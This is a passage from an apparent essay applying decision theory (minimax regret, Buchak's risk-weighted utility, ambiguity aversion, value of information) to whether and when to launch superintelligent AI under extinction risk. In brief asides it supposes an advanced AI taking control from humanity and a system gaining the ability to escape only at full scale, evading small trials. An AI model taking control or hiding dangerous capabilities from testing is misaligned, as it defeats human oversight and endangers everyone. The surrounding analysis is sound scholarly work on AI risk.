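Sunstein also describes a budget problem for a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds and just as many dangers that are merely terrible, some of them 90 percent likely. If the society spends heavily to eliminate the first catastrophe on its list, it may have nothing left for the terrible things that will almost certainly happen. A society that treated AI this way would have to do the same for every other technology that someone could plausibly call a threat to humanity.

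### When precaution requires the technology

Precautions can cause catastrophes as well as prevent them. If only a superintelligence could stop an engineered pandemic, refusing to build one is dangerous too. A strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action unless we can rule out serious harm, would then forbid both building it and refusing to build it. The milder version in the Rio Declaration avoids this contradiction because it allows cost-effective measures against both dangers, such as safety research and vaccine factories, but it doesn't settle whether to build the superintelligence.

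Advocates of precaution may see only one of the dangers. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, an educational page, reports Sunstein's suspicion that loss aversion explains some of the precautionary principle's appeal. People notice the harm a new technology might do and pay less attention to the benefits they give up without it. A death caused by a rogue AI would be a visible loss, while a death from a disease that AI might have cured is also a loss but looks like the normal course of events.

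Including outcomes worse than extinction would break the tie, but not helpfully. Suppose a launch could lead to permanent tyranny worth −5, while never launching couldn't lead to anything worse than extinction. Maximin then forbids the launch again. Now suppose somebody thinks of a tyranny worth −6 that only a launch could prevent. Maximin then requires the launch. Without probabilities or a strict test of realism, the decision depends on which side can imagine the worse outcome.

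### Minimax regret

Minimax regret takes account of missed benefits. Decision theorists usually trace it to a 1951 article in which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed Wald's theory. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In the simple version of the running example, there is no other catastrophe:

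| Option | Regret if AI would be safe | Regret if AI would be deadly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never launch | G − 1 | 0 | G − 1 |

Launching a deadly AI loses the 1 that people would have had without it. Declining a safe one loses the extra G − 1. The second loss is larger if G is above 2, so the rule recommends a launch. If G is below 2, the first loss is larger and the rule recommends "never".

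Expected utility gives the same verdict at a 50 percent risk of extinction, where launching is worth G/2, which is more than 1 if G is above 2. Expected utility weighs the two regrets by their probabilities, which are equal at 50 percent, so it favors the option with the smaller possible regret. A follower of minimax regret acts as if the risk were 50 percent even with good evidence that it is 1 percent or 99 percent.

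| Case from earlier sections | G | Break-even risk under expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 1.05 | 4.9% | Never |
| Jones, same with mortality halved | 1.4 | 29% | Never |
| Bostrom, years of life with 3% discounting | 1.8 | 44% | Never |
| Jones, mortality halved with very low discounting | 11 | 91% | Launch |
| Bostrom, years of life without discounting | 35 | 97% | Launch |

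Unlike maximin, this rule takes the size of the benefit into account. Someone who accepts Bostrom's undiscounted figure of 35 would launch, and someone who discounts at 3 percent would not. But under this rule, neither would change course if new evidence showed that the AI was safer or more dangerous than they thought.

The recommendation changes if the choice is between launching now and waiting. Suppose the future after a successful launch would last a billion years, and thirty years of safety work would make a deadly system safe. Waiting loses thirty years if the system is already safe, while launching now loses almost a billion years if it is deadly. The largest regret from waiting is far smaller, so the rule recommends waiting. The size of G no longer matters, because it multiplies both regrets equally.

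In general, the rule accepts any wait that reduces the value of success by less than half. In Bostrom's model, people now alive die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, so half would be dead after about 28 years. If we ignore the value of the years before the launch, the rule would have them wait up to 28 years for a safe system.

Adding an option can also change how the rule ranks the others. With G = 2.5 and only two options, launching beats "never". Suppose waiting is also possible, and is worth 2 whether the present system is safe or deadly. Launching a deadly system then has a regret of 2, because people could have waited, while the largest regret from "never" is still 1.5. Waiting ranks first, with a largest regret of 0.5, but "never" now ranks ahead of launching, although the payoffs from both are unchanged. Two people who use the same rule and the same payoffs can therefore disagree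 about a ban because only one of them thinks a pause is possible.

If another catastrophe would kill everyone whatever we did, both options are worth 0 in that state and neither has any regret, so the state doesn't affect the rule's recommendation. This is a clear improvement on maximin. But if a safe superintelligence would have prevented the catastrophe, "never" has a regret of G, and the rule recommends launching whenever G is above 1, rather than only when it is above 2.

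Waiting loses its advantage in the same way. Suppose a war could kill everyone during the thirty years of safety work, and a superintelligence launched today would have prevented it. The largest regret from waiting is now the whole billion years, while the largest regret from launching is still thirty years less than that, so the rule requires launching at once. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of such a war during the wait would be about 3 percent, but the rule would require the same choice even if the chance were one in a billion.

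## What follows if bad outcomes get extra weight?

Risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, lies between expected utility and maximin because it uses every outcome and probability but can give extra weight to the worse outcomes. John Quiggin had published an identical formula in 1982, as Kenny Easwaran points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026). Quiggin was describing how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational.

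### Counting up from the worst outcome

The rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the chooser is sure to get at least. For each step up to the next better outcome, it multiplies the gain in utility by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that much, and adds the result to the total. The risk function r turns probabilities into weights. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and its shape in between depends on the person.

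In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) describes a choice between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of failure (utility 1), 50 percent of moderate success (4), 29 percent of great success (6) and 1 percent of amazing success (7).

| Utility reached | Probability of at least this much | Improvement | Counted with r(x) = x | Counted with r(x) = x² |
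|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 4.01 | 3.10 |

With r(x) = x, the total is ordinary expected utility, and the start-up narrowly beats the stable job. With r(x) = x², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, so the person takes the stable job. The rule also allows r(x) = √x, which gives uncertain improvements more weight than their probability and makes the start-up worth 4.88.

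A convenient family of risk functions is r(x) = x^k, where a higher k means more caution. At k = 100, even an 80 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only about two in ten billion. Very steep functions therefore come close to maximin, which considers only the worst outcome.

### The launch, reweighted

In the running example, the worst outcome of a launch is extinction, at 0. The only improvement is G, and its probability is 1 − p. The launch is worth (1 − p)^k × G, and never launching is worth 1, so the break-even extinction probability is

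p* = 1 − G^(−1/k).

Suppose p is 40 percent and G is 2. Under expected utility, the launch is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the chooser goes ahead. At k = 2, the launch is worth only 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the chooser refuses.

| Case | k = 1 (expected utility) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Jones, same with mortality halved | 29% | 20% | 16% | 7% |
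| G = 2 | 50% | 37% | 29% | 13% |
| Bostrom, G = 35 | 97% | 91% | 83% | 51% |

If an expected utility maximiser would accept only a small risk, a more cautious chooser would accept roughly that risk divided by k. A chooser with k = 2, for example, treats a 1 percent risk of extinction much as an expected utility maximiser treats a 2 percent risk. Moderate caution makes less difference when G is very large. Someone with k = 2 would still accept an 83 percent risk for Bostrom's 35-fold gain.

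A curvature of γ = 0.5 in the value of extra years gave the same 29 and 83 percent. In any choice between life as it is and a gamble on success or extinction, this curvature and the extra weight on bad outcomes lead to the same decision if k = 1/(1 − γ). But a person can have both attitudes. With Bostrom's γ of 0.26 and k = 2, the acceptable risk of death would be 23 percent for twice the years and 73 percent for 35 times as many. The 23 percent fits people's reluctance to take the coin flip better than the 40 percent that his curvature alone implies.

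Extra weight on bad outcomes doesn't always favour a longer wait. For someone who cares only about living to see a successful launch, every launch date has the same two possible outcomes, so the best date is the one with the highest chance of success, whatever the risk function. Extra weight matters if waiting also makes success less valuable. Suppose a delay raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 percent but makes success worth 15 percent less. Launching now has the higher expected utility, at 0.80G compared with 0.77G for waiting. With k = 2, waiting is better, at 0.69G compared with 0.64G for launching now.

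### Less abrupt than maximin

Harsanyi objected that maximin treats a one-in-a-billion plane crash like a one-in-two crash. Buchak's rule avoids this because r is continuous, so the weight of a crash approaches zero as its probability does. The rule also gives an answer when "never" carries some risk of extinction. A one-in-a-billion risk barely changes the break-even, while a 10 percent risk raises it from 29 to 36 percent when G = 2 and k = 2.

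Maximin would need a function r with r(1) = 1 and r(x) = 0 for every smaller x. Buchak excludes it by requiring r to keep rising. According to Easwaran, she does this because a person reasoning about how to reach their goals should give every possible improvement some weight, and maximin gives no weight to improvements that leave the worst outcome unchanged.

Easwaran lets the weights run up to infinity, for example with −log(1 − x), so that the worst outcome comes first but, unlike in maximin, the other outcomes still count. If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, the chooser compares the rest. Suppose again that a launch carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and all the hazards under "never" add up to 0.5 percent. Ordinary maximin can't rank the two, but Easwaran's function gives the launch a value of 3.0G and "never" a value of 5.3, so launching is better if G is above about 1.8.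 If the other hazards are one in a billion, G has to be above about 6.9. The required G keeps growing as those hazards shrink, and if they are zero, the rule forbids a launch, as maximin does.

### Is it rational to choose this way?

The dispute over Buchak's rule begins with a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version that Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, uses, the result depends on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, the options are:

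| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| A3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| A4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A1 to A2, and A4 to A3. Maximizing expected utility can't produce this pattern, whatever utilities they assign to the prizes. A1 and A2 pay the same for numbers 12 to 100, and so do A3 and A4. For the other numbers, A1 matches A3 and A2 matches A4. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, states in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who picks A1 should also pick A3.

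Buchak's rule allows the common pattern of choosing A1 over A2 and A4 over A3. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. With k = 2, the sure $1 million (A1) is worth 1 and A2 is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so A1 ranks higher. A3 is worth 0.0121 and the gamble on $5 million (A4) is worth 0.02, so A4 ranks higher.

The same numbers apply to launching an AI if 0 stands for extinction, 1 for life as it is now and 2 for success. Suppose the AI has an 89 percent chance of changing nothing, a 10 percent chance of succeeding and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A chooser with k = 2 refuses to launch. Now suppose that in the 89 percent of cases, some other catastrophe would kill everyone whether or not we launched. The same chooser launches, although launching makes no difference in those cases.

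Defenders of the sure-thing principle consider such preferences plainly irrational. Buchak replies that people with these preferences have consistent values and reason consistently about how to realise them. In the launch example, refusing guarantees survival in the first situation but not in the second, so someone who cares about guarantees has a reason to treat the two differently. She also argues that anyone who makes a decision based on their values must settle how much a guarantee matters compared with a chance of something better. Expected utility is one way to settle this, but she denies that it is the only rational one.

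Another way to explain the Allais choices is to keep expected utility and count regret as part of the outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than just winning nothing. Buchak argues in her book that her theory is not just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. The regret explanation is weak for a launch that could cause extinction, because nobody would be left to regret the decision.

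Buchak also proves a representation theorem: anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they followed her rule. The preferences determine the person's probabilities and risk function exactly, and their utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Easwaran states seven axioms, roughly as follows.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The chooser can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never go round in a circle. |
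| Statewise dominance | A gamble that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and strictly better if it is better in a state that matters. |
| Preference richness | Some outcomes are better than others, and there are enough of them to adjust one gamble until it is exactly as good as another. |
| Small event continuity | Changing the outcome of a sufficiently improbable event doesn't reverse a strict preference. |
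| Comonotonic Archimedean axiom | No sequence of equal improvements can go on for ever between two fixed outcomes. |
| Comonotonic trade-off consistency | Trade-offs between outcomes stay the same across gambles that order the states in the same way. |
| Strong comparative probability | Which of two events the chooser would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes. |

Gambles are "comonotonic" if no two of them rank a pair of states in opposite orders. Expected utility requires consistent trade-offs across all gambles, while Buchak requires them only within comonotonic groups. The Allais choices fall outside that limit because drawing a 50 is better than drawing a 1 under A2 but worse under A3. The theorem narrows the disagreement to whether consistency should extend to gambles that order the states differently, but it doesn't prove that Buchak is right.

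### Losing over a series of choices

Critics also argue that people who follow Buchak's rule can lose money for certain over a series of choices. Suppose someone with k = 2 holds A2 and can pay a small fee, worth 0.005 in utility, to exchange it for A1. They pay, because A1 minus the fee is worth 0.995 to them and A2 is worth only 0.9901. If the number is above 11, they end up with $1 million minus the fee, whereas A2 would have paid the full million.

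If the number is 11 or lower, they learn this and can pay the fee again to switch back. The chance of $5 million is now ten in eleven, which is worth about 0.83 × 2 = 1.65, so they give up the sure million and pay. They end up with the ticket they started with, having paid two fees. Whatever the number is, they would have done better to leave A2 alone.

Buchak argues in her book that neither this charge nor any other shows that only expected utility is rational. One possible defence is that someone who foresees the second exchange won't pay for the first. But if the same person were given A1 for free, with the option to switch later, they would pay not to learn whether the number is 11 or lower. Learning this would tempt them to switch, and the whole plan would then be worth 0.9901 instead of 1.

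According to the philosophers Kacper Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Buchak defends avoiding free information because it may be misleading. In the example, if the number is 1, learning that it is 11 or lower makes $5 million look likely and leads the person to lose everything. Information can mislead in this way, but avoiding it is still an awkward policy for AI. In the launch version of the Allais choice, a cautious developer could have a reason to refuse a free test showing whether the system would change anything. Expected utility never gives a reason to refuse free information that can only affect one's own choice.

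### Outcomes worse than extinction

A permanent tyranny, as in the maximin examples, could be worse than extinction. Suppose humanity's future has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, with extinction still at 0. Its expected utility is +2, so it is better than extinction. With k = 2 the calculation starts at −10 and adds an improvement of 20 with a weight of 0.36, which gives

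−10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8.

The chooser now prefers extinction. With k = 2, the chooser prefers survival only if the chance of the bad future is below about 29 percent, compared with 50 percent under expected utility.

A much smaller chance of such a future can change the decision about a launch. Suppose G is 2 and a launch fails 22 percent of the time. If every failure means extinction, a chooser with k = 2 values the launch at 1.22 and goes ahead. If 2 of those 22 percentage points instead lead to a future worth −10, the chooser values the launch at only 0.82 and refuses. The launch's expected utility also falls, from 1.56 to 1.36, but someone maximizing expected utility would still go ahead.

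### Pettigrew's two charities

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses this pattern to challenge longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility. Pettigrew keeps their view of what makes the future good but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule.

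His unit of utility is one year of an extraordinarily happy human life. A future in which ten billion people live this way for a billion years is worth 10¹⁹, and a future of equally intense suffering is worth −10¹⁹.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
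| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to one of two imaginary charities or do nothing. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years of life, and the Quiet End Foundation removes about as many.

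When k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew calls this level of caution moderate. A birdwatcher with about this much caution would prefer a guaranteed 35 new species to a coin flip between 100 and none.

The reversal comes from the weights. The long happy future is a hundred times more probable than the miserable one, but because it is the best outcome, its weight at k = 1.5 is its probability raised to the power 1.5, or about one in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst outcome, and its weight is about one and a half times its probability, or one in 6.7 million. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the cautious donor wants both to become less likely. With Pettigrew's numbers, the reversal happens at a k of about 1.4.

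Pettigrew finds that the ranking holds for k of at least 1.5 whatever the starting probability of extinction, including Ord's estimate of one in six. It also holds under some changes in values. If great art and science add to the value of a happy future, the ranking holds at k = 1.5 until they multiply that value by about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 until they multiply it by about 8. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he notes that if suffering can be more intense than pleasure, as some people think, even expected utility might favour the Quiet End Foundation.

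The result is less secure if both charities also spend money on improving any long future. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice, but at k = 2, the Quiet End Foundation remains better even if the spending makes a long happy future eighteen times more likely relative to a miserable one.

The probability of misery also matters a great deal. With Pettigrew's other numbers and k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if the miserable future is a third as likely as he assumes. At k = 2, misery would have to be about a tenth as likely. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in thirty million, so a moderately cautious person can't draw a firm conclusion from this model.

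Pettigrew hopes people will think more carefully about the place of risk in moral decisions, but he doesn't ask them to act on the argument by changing where they give. He expects many readers to see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the premises, and writes of his own overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He also argues that even donors who aren't cautious themselves should favour the Quiet End Foundation, but that argument depends on whose attitude to risk should count when one person chooses for others.

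### Why a cautious person need not hasten extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh dispute that last step, partly because our choices affect which future people will exist and how cautious they will be. They also argue that someone who is already cautious does not have to work toward extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mainly argue that turning a miserable future into extinction is a poor way to avoid it. Everyone who follows Buchak's rule, however cautious, would prefer a good or even a mediocre future if the same effort could achieve it. A donor could therefore work against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty or factory farming, which would probably also help people now alive. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that such threats are hard to remove for good, so extinction might still prevent more misery per dollar.

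They respond that a peaceful charity like the Quiet End Foundation couldn't work. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop having children, accepts that success would require complete compliance and no accidents. More effective methods would involve runaway climate change, terrible weapons or hurrying towards dangerous AI. Any of these could leave survivors in a much worse world. An advanced AI, for example, might take control from humanity without wiping it out.

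Both replies are about which actions are available and what they would cause. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options. They show that Pettigrew's conclusion is bad practical advice, but leave open whether a cautious longtermist should welcome a painless extinction that happened by chance.

They also describe a case that raises a problem for the rule itself. There is a 70 percent chance that two planets will both become utopias and a 30 percent chance that both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With k = 2, the gamble on one planet is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, so a cautious chooser would rather have both planets extinct.

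Humanity can end itself now and leave the other planet to its fate, an option worth −2. Or it can wait for a technology that has a 50 percent chance of letting it reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there, and then end itself whether or not the technology worked. Waiting has a lower value, −15.5, even though it seems better because it offers an even chance of 0 and otherwise leaves the same gamble as before.

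Waiting halves the probability of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30 to 15 percent, and lowers its weight from 0.51 to 0.28. It also halves the probability of a utopia, from 70 to 35 percent, but lowers its weight by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12. The new middle outcome therefore gets more of its weight from the utopia than from the dystopia.

Buchak's defence of avoiding information doesn't help here, because waiting for a useful ability can't mislead anyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this case justifies giving up the rule. But the case does weaken the claim that the rule captures ordinary caution, since cautious people usually want more ways to prevent a disaster. Much of the argument for delaying AI also depends on the value of gaining such abilities.

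### Which way does caution point?

Buchak herself has applied the rule to the long-term future, and her advice differs from Pettigrew's. According to the earlier draft of his paper, she argued in a 2019 lecture that when deciding how to spend a fixed sum, we should prioritize preventing extinction, then the health of people now alive, and then improving the chance of a wonderful distant future. A cautious chooser gives more weight to preventing a bad outcome such as extinction than to improving one that may already be good, as long as nothing much worse than extinction is being considered.

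Extra weight on the worst outcome can change the choice from never launching an AI to launching it. Suppose "never" leaves a 5 percent chance of a permanent human tyranny, worth −10, and a 95 percent chance that life goes on, worth 1. A launch would prevent the tyranny and bring G = 2 if it succeeded, but it has an 80 percent chance of killing everyone. "Never" has the higher expected utility, at 0.45 against 0.40 for the launch. With k = 2, the launch is worth 0.08 and "never" is worth −0.07, so the more cautious chooser launches.

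If instead only the AI could bring about the tyranny, the same caution would count against the launch. Greater risk aversion can therefore count for or against launching AI, depending on which outcome is worst and which choice makes it more likely.

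## What if nobody can say how likely extinction is?

Buchak's rule reweights probabilities, so it needs probabilities to start with, and the ones people give for AI differ widely. Aaronson put the chance of an extinction in which the race to build generative AI played a central part at about 2 percent. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a figure of 75 percent in a worked example, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adopts.

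The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The 75 percent is the chance of an irreversible loss of human control, which people might survive. It also assumes that AI advances at full speed, taking about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose someone accepts the 75 percent but thinks that such a full-speed run has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, and that one in three losses of control would end in extinction. Their probability of extinction by this route is 2.5 percent, close to Aaronson's.

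Careful wording can't remove all of the disagreement. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often one causes extinction. Humanity's record so far doesn't help much either, because anyone alive to look back will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was.

Dominitz and Manski describe a similar difficulty in surveys. Suppose 70 percent of people answer a poll and 60 percent of those support a candidate. Support among everyone is then between 42 and 72 percent, depending on the views of the 30 percent who didn't answer. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, can do that. A stronger assumption gives a more precise but less credible answer.

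The AI systems that have been tested are like the people who answered the poll, and a superintelligence is like the people who didn't. Suppose the tests implied an extinction risk of 5 percent for a system like those tested. If we assume that a superintelligence would be equally dangerous, its risk is also 5 percent. If we assume only that it would be between one and twelve times as dangerous, its risk is between 5 and 60 percent. The second assumption is easier to believe, but a follower of expected utility can't use it to decide what to do when G = 2, because the break-even risk of 50 percent lies inside that range.

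One answer is to pick a number anyway, such as the midpoint of the range, 32.5 percent. The launch is then worth 1.35 and "never" is worth 1. Harsanyi would have approved of this approach, but Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing a number.

### Going by the worst probability in the range

When the odds are unknown, many people don't act as if they had settled on a probability. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of red and black balls, one with half of each colour and the other with an unknown mix. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball, many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because they would have to think that red and black each had less than an even chance in the second urn.

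Maxmin expected utility, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, does explain it. The chooser works out each option's expected utility at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest result is highest. If the share of red balls could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour has at worst a 30 percent chance of winning, which is lower than the 50 percent chance in the first urn.

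Unlike maximin, this rule counts the good outcomes. With G = 2 and a range of 5 to 60 percent, a launch is worth between 1.9 and 0.8. The rule rejects launching because 0.8 is less than 1, the value of "never". But it would favor launching if G were above 2.5, and with Bostrom's figure of 35 the launch would be worth at least 14. The two rules agree for every value of G only if the range extends to certain extinction.

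Leonid Hurwicz had suggested a less pessimistic rule in 1951, which mixes the worst and best results. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, writes the mix as

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is the chooser's degree of caution. Setting α to 1 gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In the running example, the launch is worth 0.8α + 1.9(1 − α), or 1.9 − 1.1α, so the chooser launches if α is below about 0.82.

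| Weight on the worst case (α) | Acts as if the risk were | Value of launching at G = 2 | G needed to justify a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 46% | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 5% | 1.90 | 1.05 |

The second column shows a weakness of the Hurwicz rule. In this simple choice, someone with an α of 0.75 acts the same as someone who believes the risk is 46 percent, and nobody has a better argument for a particular α than for a particular probability. But the rule does let people agree on the range, which is about evidence, and argue separately about how cautious to be.

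An ambiguity-averse planner will also give up more for safety. Suppose a safe launch is worth 2, and a safety measure would make the launch completely safe. A planner who uses the midpoint expects 1.35 from launching without the measure, so they would give up at most 0.65 for it. A planner who uses the worst probability would never launch without the measure and would get 1, so they would give up as much as 1 for it.

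### When the danger of not launching is a range too

Now suppose "never" carries a risk q of extinction from another catastrophe, which a successful superintelligence would prevent. "Never" is then worth 1 − q, and q is also uncertain.

If q lies between 1 and 10 percent, the worst case for "never" is 0.9, which is better than the 0.8 for launching, so maxmin expected utility favors "never". If q could be as high as 30 percent, the worst case for "never" falls to 0.7 and the rule favors launching. The switch happens when the top of the range for q passes 20 percent, even if everyone thinks such a high figure is unlikely. Advocates of speed therefore have as much reason to widen this range as advocates of delay have to widen the range for AI.

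Someone who distrusts both worst cases could ask for unanimity, a standard Mudekereza takes from the economist Truman Bewley. Launching is then clearly better only if it has the higher expected utility at every plausible combination of probabilities. With q between 1 and 30 percent, launching doesn't meet this standard, because if the AI risk is 60 percent and the other risk is 1 percent, launching is worth 0.8 and "never" is worth 0.99.

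But that combination may not be plausible, because the same thing, such as how competent governments are, could drive both risks. Competent governments might mean a 5 percent risk from launching and a 1 percent risk from not launching, and incompetent ones 60 and 30 percent. Both ranges are the same as before, but launching now wins in both cases, by 1.9 to 0.99 and by 0.8 to 0.7.

When different probabilities lead to different rankings of the options, the unanimity standard gives no ranking. A natural response is to keep to the status quo until another option is clearly better, but people can disagree about whether the status quo is a world without superintelligence or a world in which companies are already trying to build it.

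### Whose estimate should a planner use?

Each expert a government consults may also be wrong in a way that nobody has thought of. Mudekereza models a planner who worries about this and imagines an opponent who can replace the experts' probabilities with worse ones. The opponent incurs a penalty that grows as the replacements move further from the nearest plausible estimate. A number λ sets the size of the penalty, so a low λ means a very worried planner.

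If the only plausible estimate of the extinction risk is p, his formula makes a launch worth

−λ × ln[(1 − p)e^(−G/λ) + p].

With G = 2 and λ = 1, the break-even risk is about 27 percent, compared with 50 percent under expected utility. A planner whose best guess is 32.5 percent would launch if they trusted that guess completely, but would refuse if they doubted it as much as λ = 1 represents.

Mudekereza proves that, under certain conditions, a planner whose experts disagree adopts one person's beliefs and never averages the experts'. If one expert put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and another at 60 percent, most people would expect the planner to use something in between. The later version, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this result.

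In the proof, the planner chooses the beliefs under which the best available policy gives the highest welfare. Suppose the only policies are launching and never launching, and λ is 1. Under the 5 percent estimate, the best policy is to launch, which gives welfare of 1.72. Under the 60 percent estimate, the best policy is never to launch, which gives only 1. The planner therefore adopts the optimist's 5 percent estimate and launches. It is hard to see this as caution, because the planner guards against small errors in the chosen estimate but chooses it for the high welfare it implies.

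Mudekereza mentions extinction, citing Jones, as one of the fears that divide experts on AI, but doesn't work through Jones's model. His first model still shows how much the method matters, since the planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years at a yearly hazard of 1 percent and never switches it on at 2 percent. If one adviser believes each figure, the planner could do any of the following:

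| Method | Years of AI | Extinction risk if the hazard is 1% | Extinction risk if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the worst estimate | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Give the two estimates equal weight | 7.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Adopt the estimate that promises most | 40 | 33% | 55% |

The last row assumes that the planner worries very little about errors. A more worried planner would shorten the run but would still start from the more optimistic adviser.

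Mudekereza finds that compromise becomes possible if the planner uses only beliefs that everyone whose preferences count considers plausible. This requires people to have sufficiently different tastes and at least one belief in common. Suppose one person thinks the risk is between 5 and 30 percent and another thinks it is between 20 and 60 percent. The planner then considers only the overlap, 20 to 30 percent, and launches at G = 2. The second person's fear of a 60 percent risk would have stopped the launch under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but here it has no effect. It is questionable to ignore the worst estimates because others don't share them, since the people who hold them may know something the others don't.

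### Learning before an irreversible step

People could wait for better estimates instead of choosing among the ones they have. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 5 or 60 percent, and a few years of study would show which. With G = 2, launching at once is worth 1.35. If people study the risk first, they can launch if it is 5 percent, which is worth 1.9, and refuse if it is 60 percent, which is worth 1, for an average of 1.45.

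The extra 0.1 is the value of keeping the choice open, which matters because nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. If people could reliably switch off a deadly system in time, they could launch first and find out whether it was safe. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it loses less than about 10.5 percent of the value of success, which allows a wait of a little over four years at the death rate in Bostrom's model.

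Learning has this value only if it could change the decision. With G = 35, a launch is worth 14 even at a risk of 60 percent, so someone choosing between launching and never launching would go ahead whatever the study found. For that person, waiting makes sense only if it lowers the risk.

Researchers also disagree about how people learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where understanding improves as time passes, from learning by doing, where people learn by developing or using the technology. It places *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in the first group and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans on the rate of AI adoption in the second. Holding back gives up some benefits but brings information if knowledge comes with time. It also delays the discovery of any harms that show up only in use.

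Suppose a limited trial would reveal whether the full launch carries a 5 or a 60 percent risk, but the trial itself has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction. Running the trial first is worth 0.98 × 1.45 = 1.42 on average, which is better than launching at once or never launching. The trial is better than an immediate launch as long as its own risk is below about 7 percent.

A follower of maxmin expected utility who won't put odds on the two possibilities would refuse the trial. If the risk turns out to be 60 percent, people will have faced a 2 percent danger just to learn that they shouldn't launch, which leaves them with 0.98 instead of 1. The follower would refuse even if the trial's risk were one in a million. Someone using the Hurwicz mix with an α of 0.75 would value the trial at 1.20 and go ahead.

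Learning by doing is much less useful if the danger appears only at full scale. A small trial can reveal that a system gives bad medical advice, but a system that becomes able to escape only after further improvement might pass every small trial. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because people had learned a great deal from continued scaling without significant harm. Even if they are right about those systems, that experience is weak evidence about the risk of extinction from much more capable ones.

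### A speed limit for a company that knows more than its regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning at once. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down later. Society gains from more of the technology if it is good and loses if it is bad. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to go ahead, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

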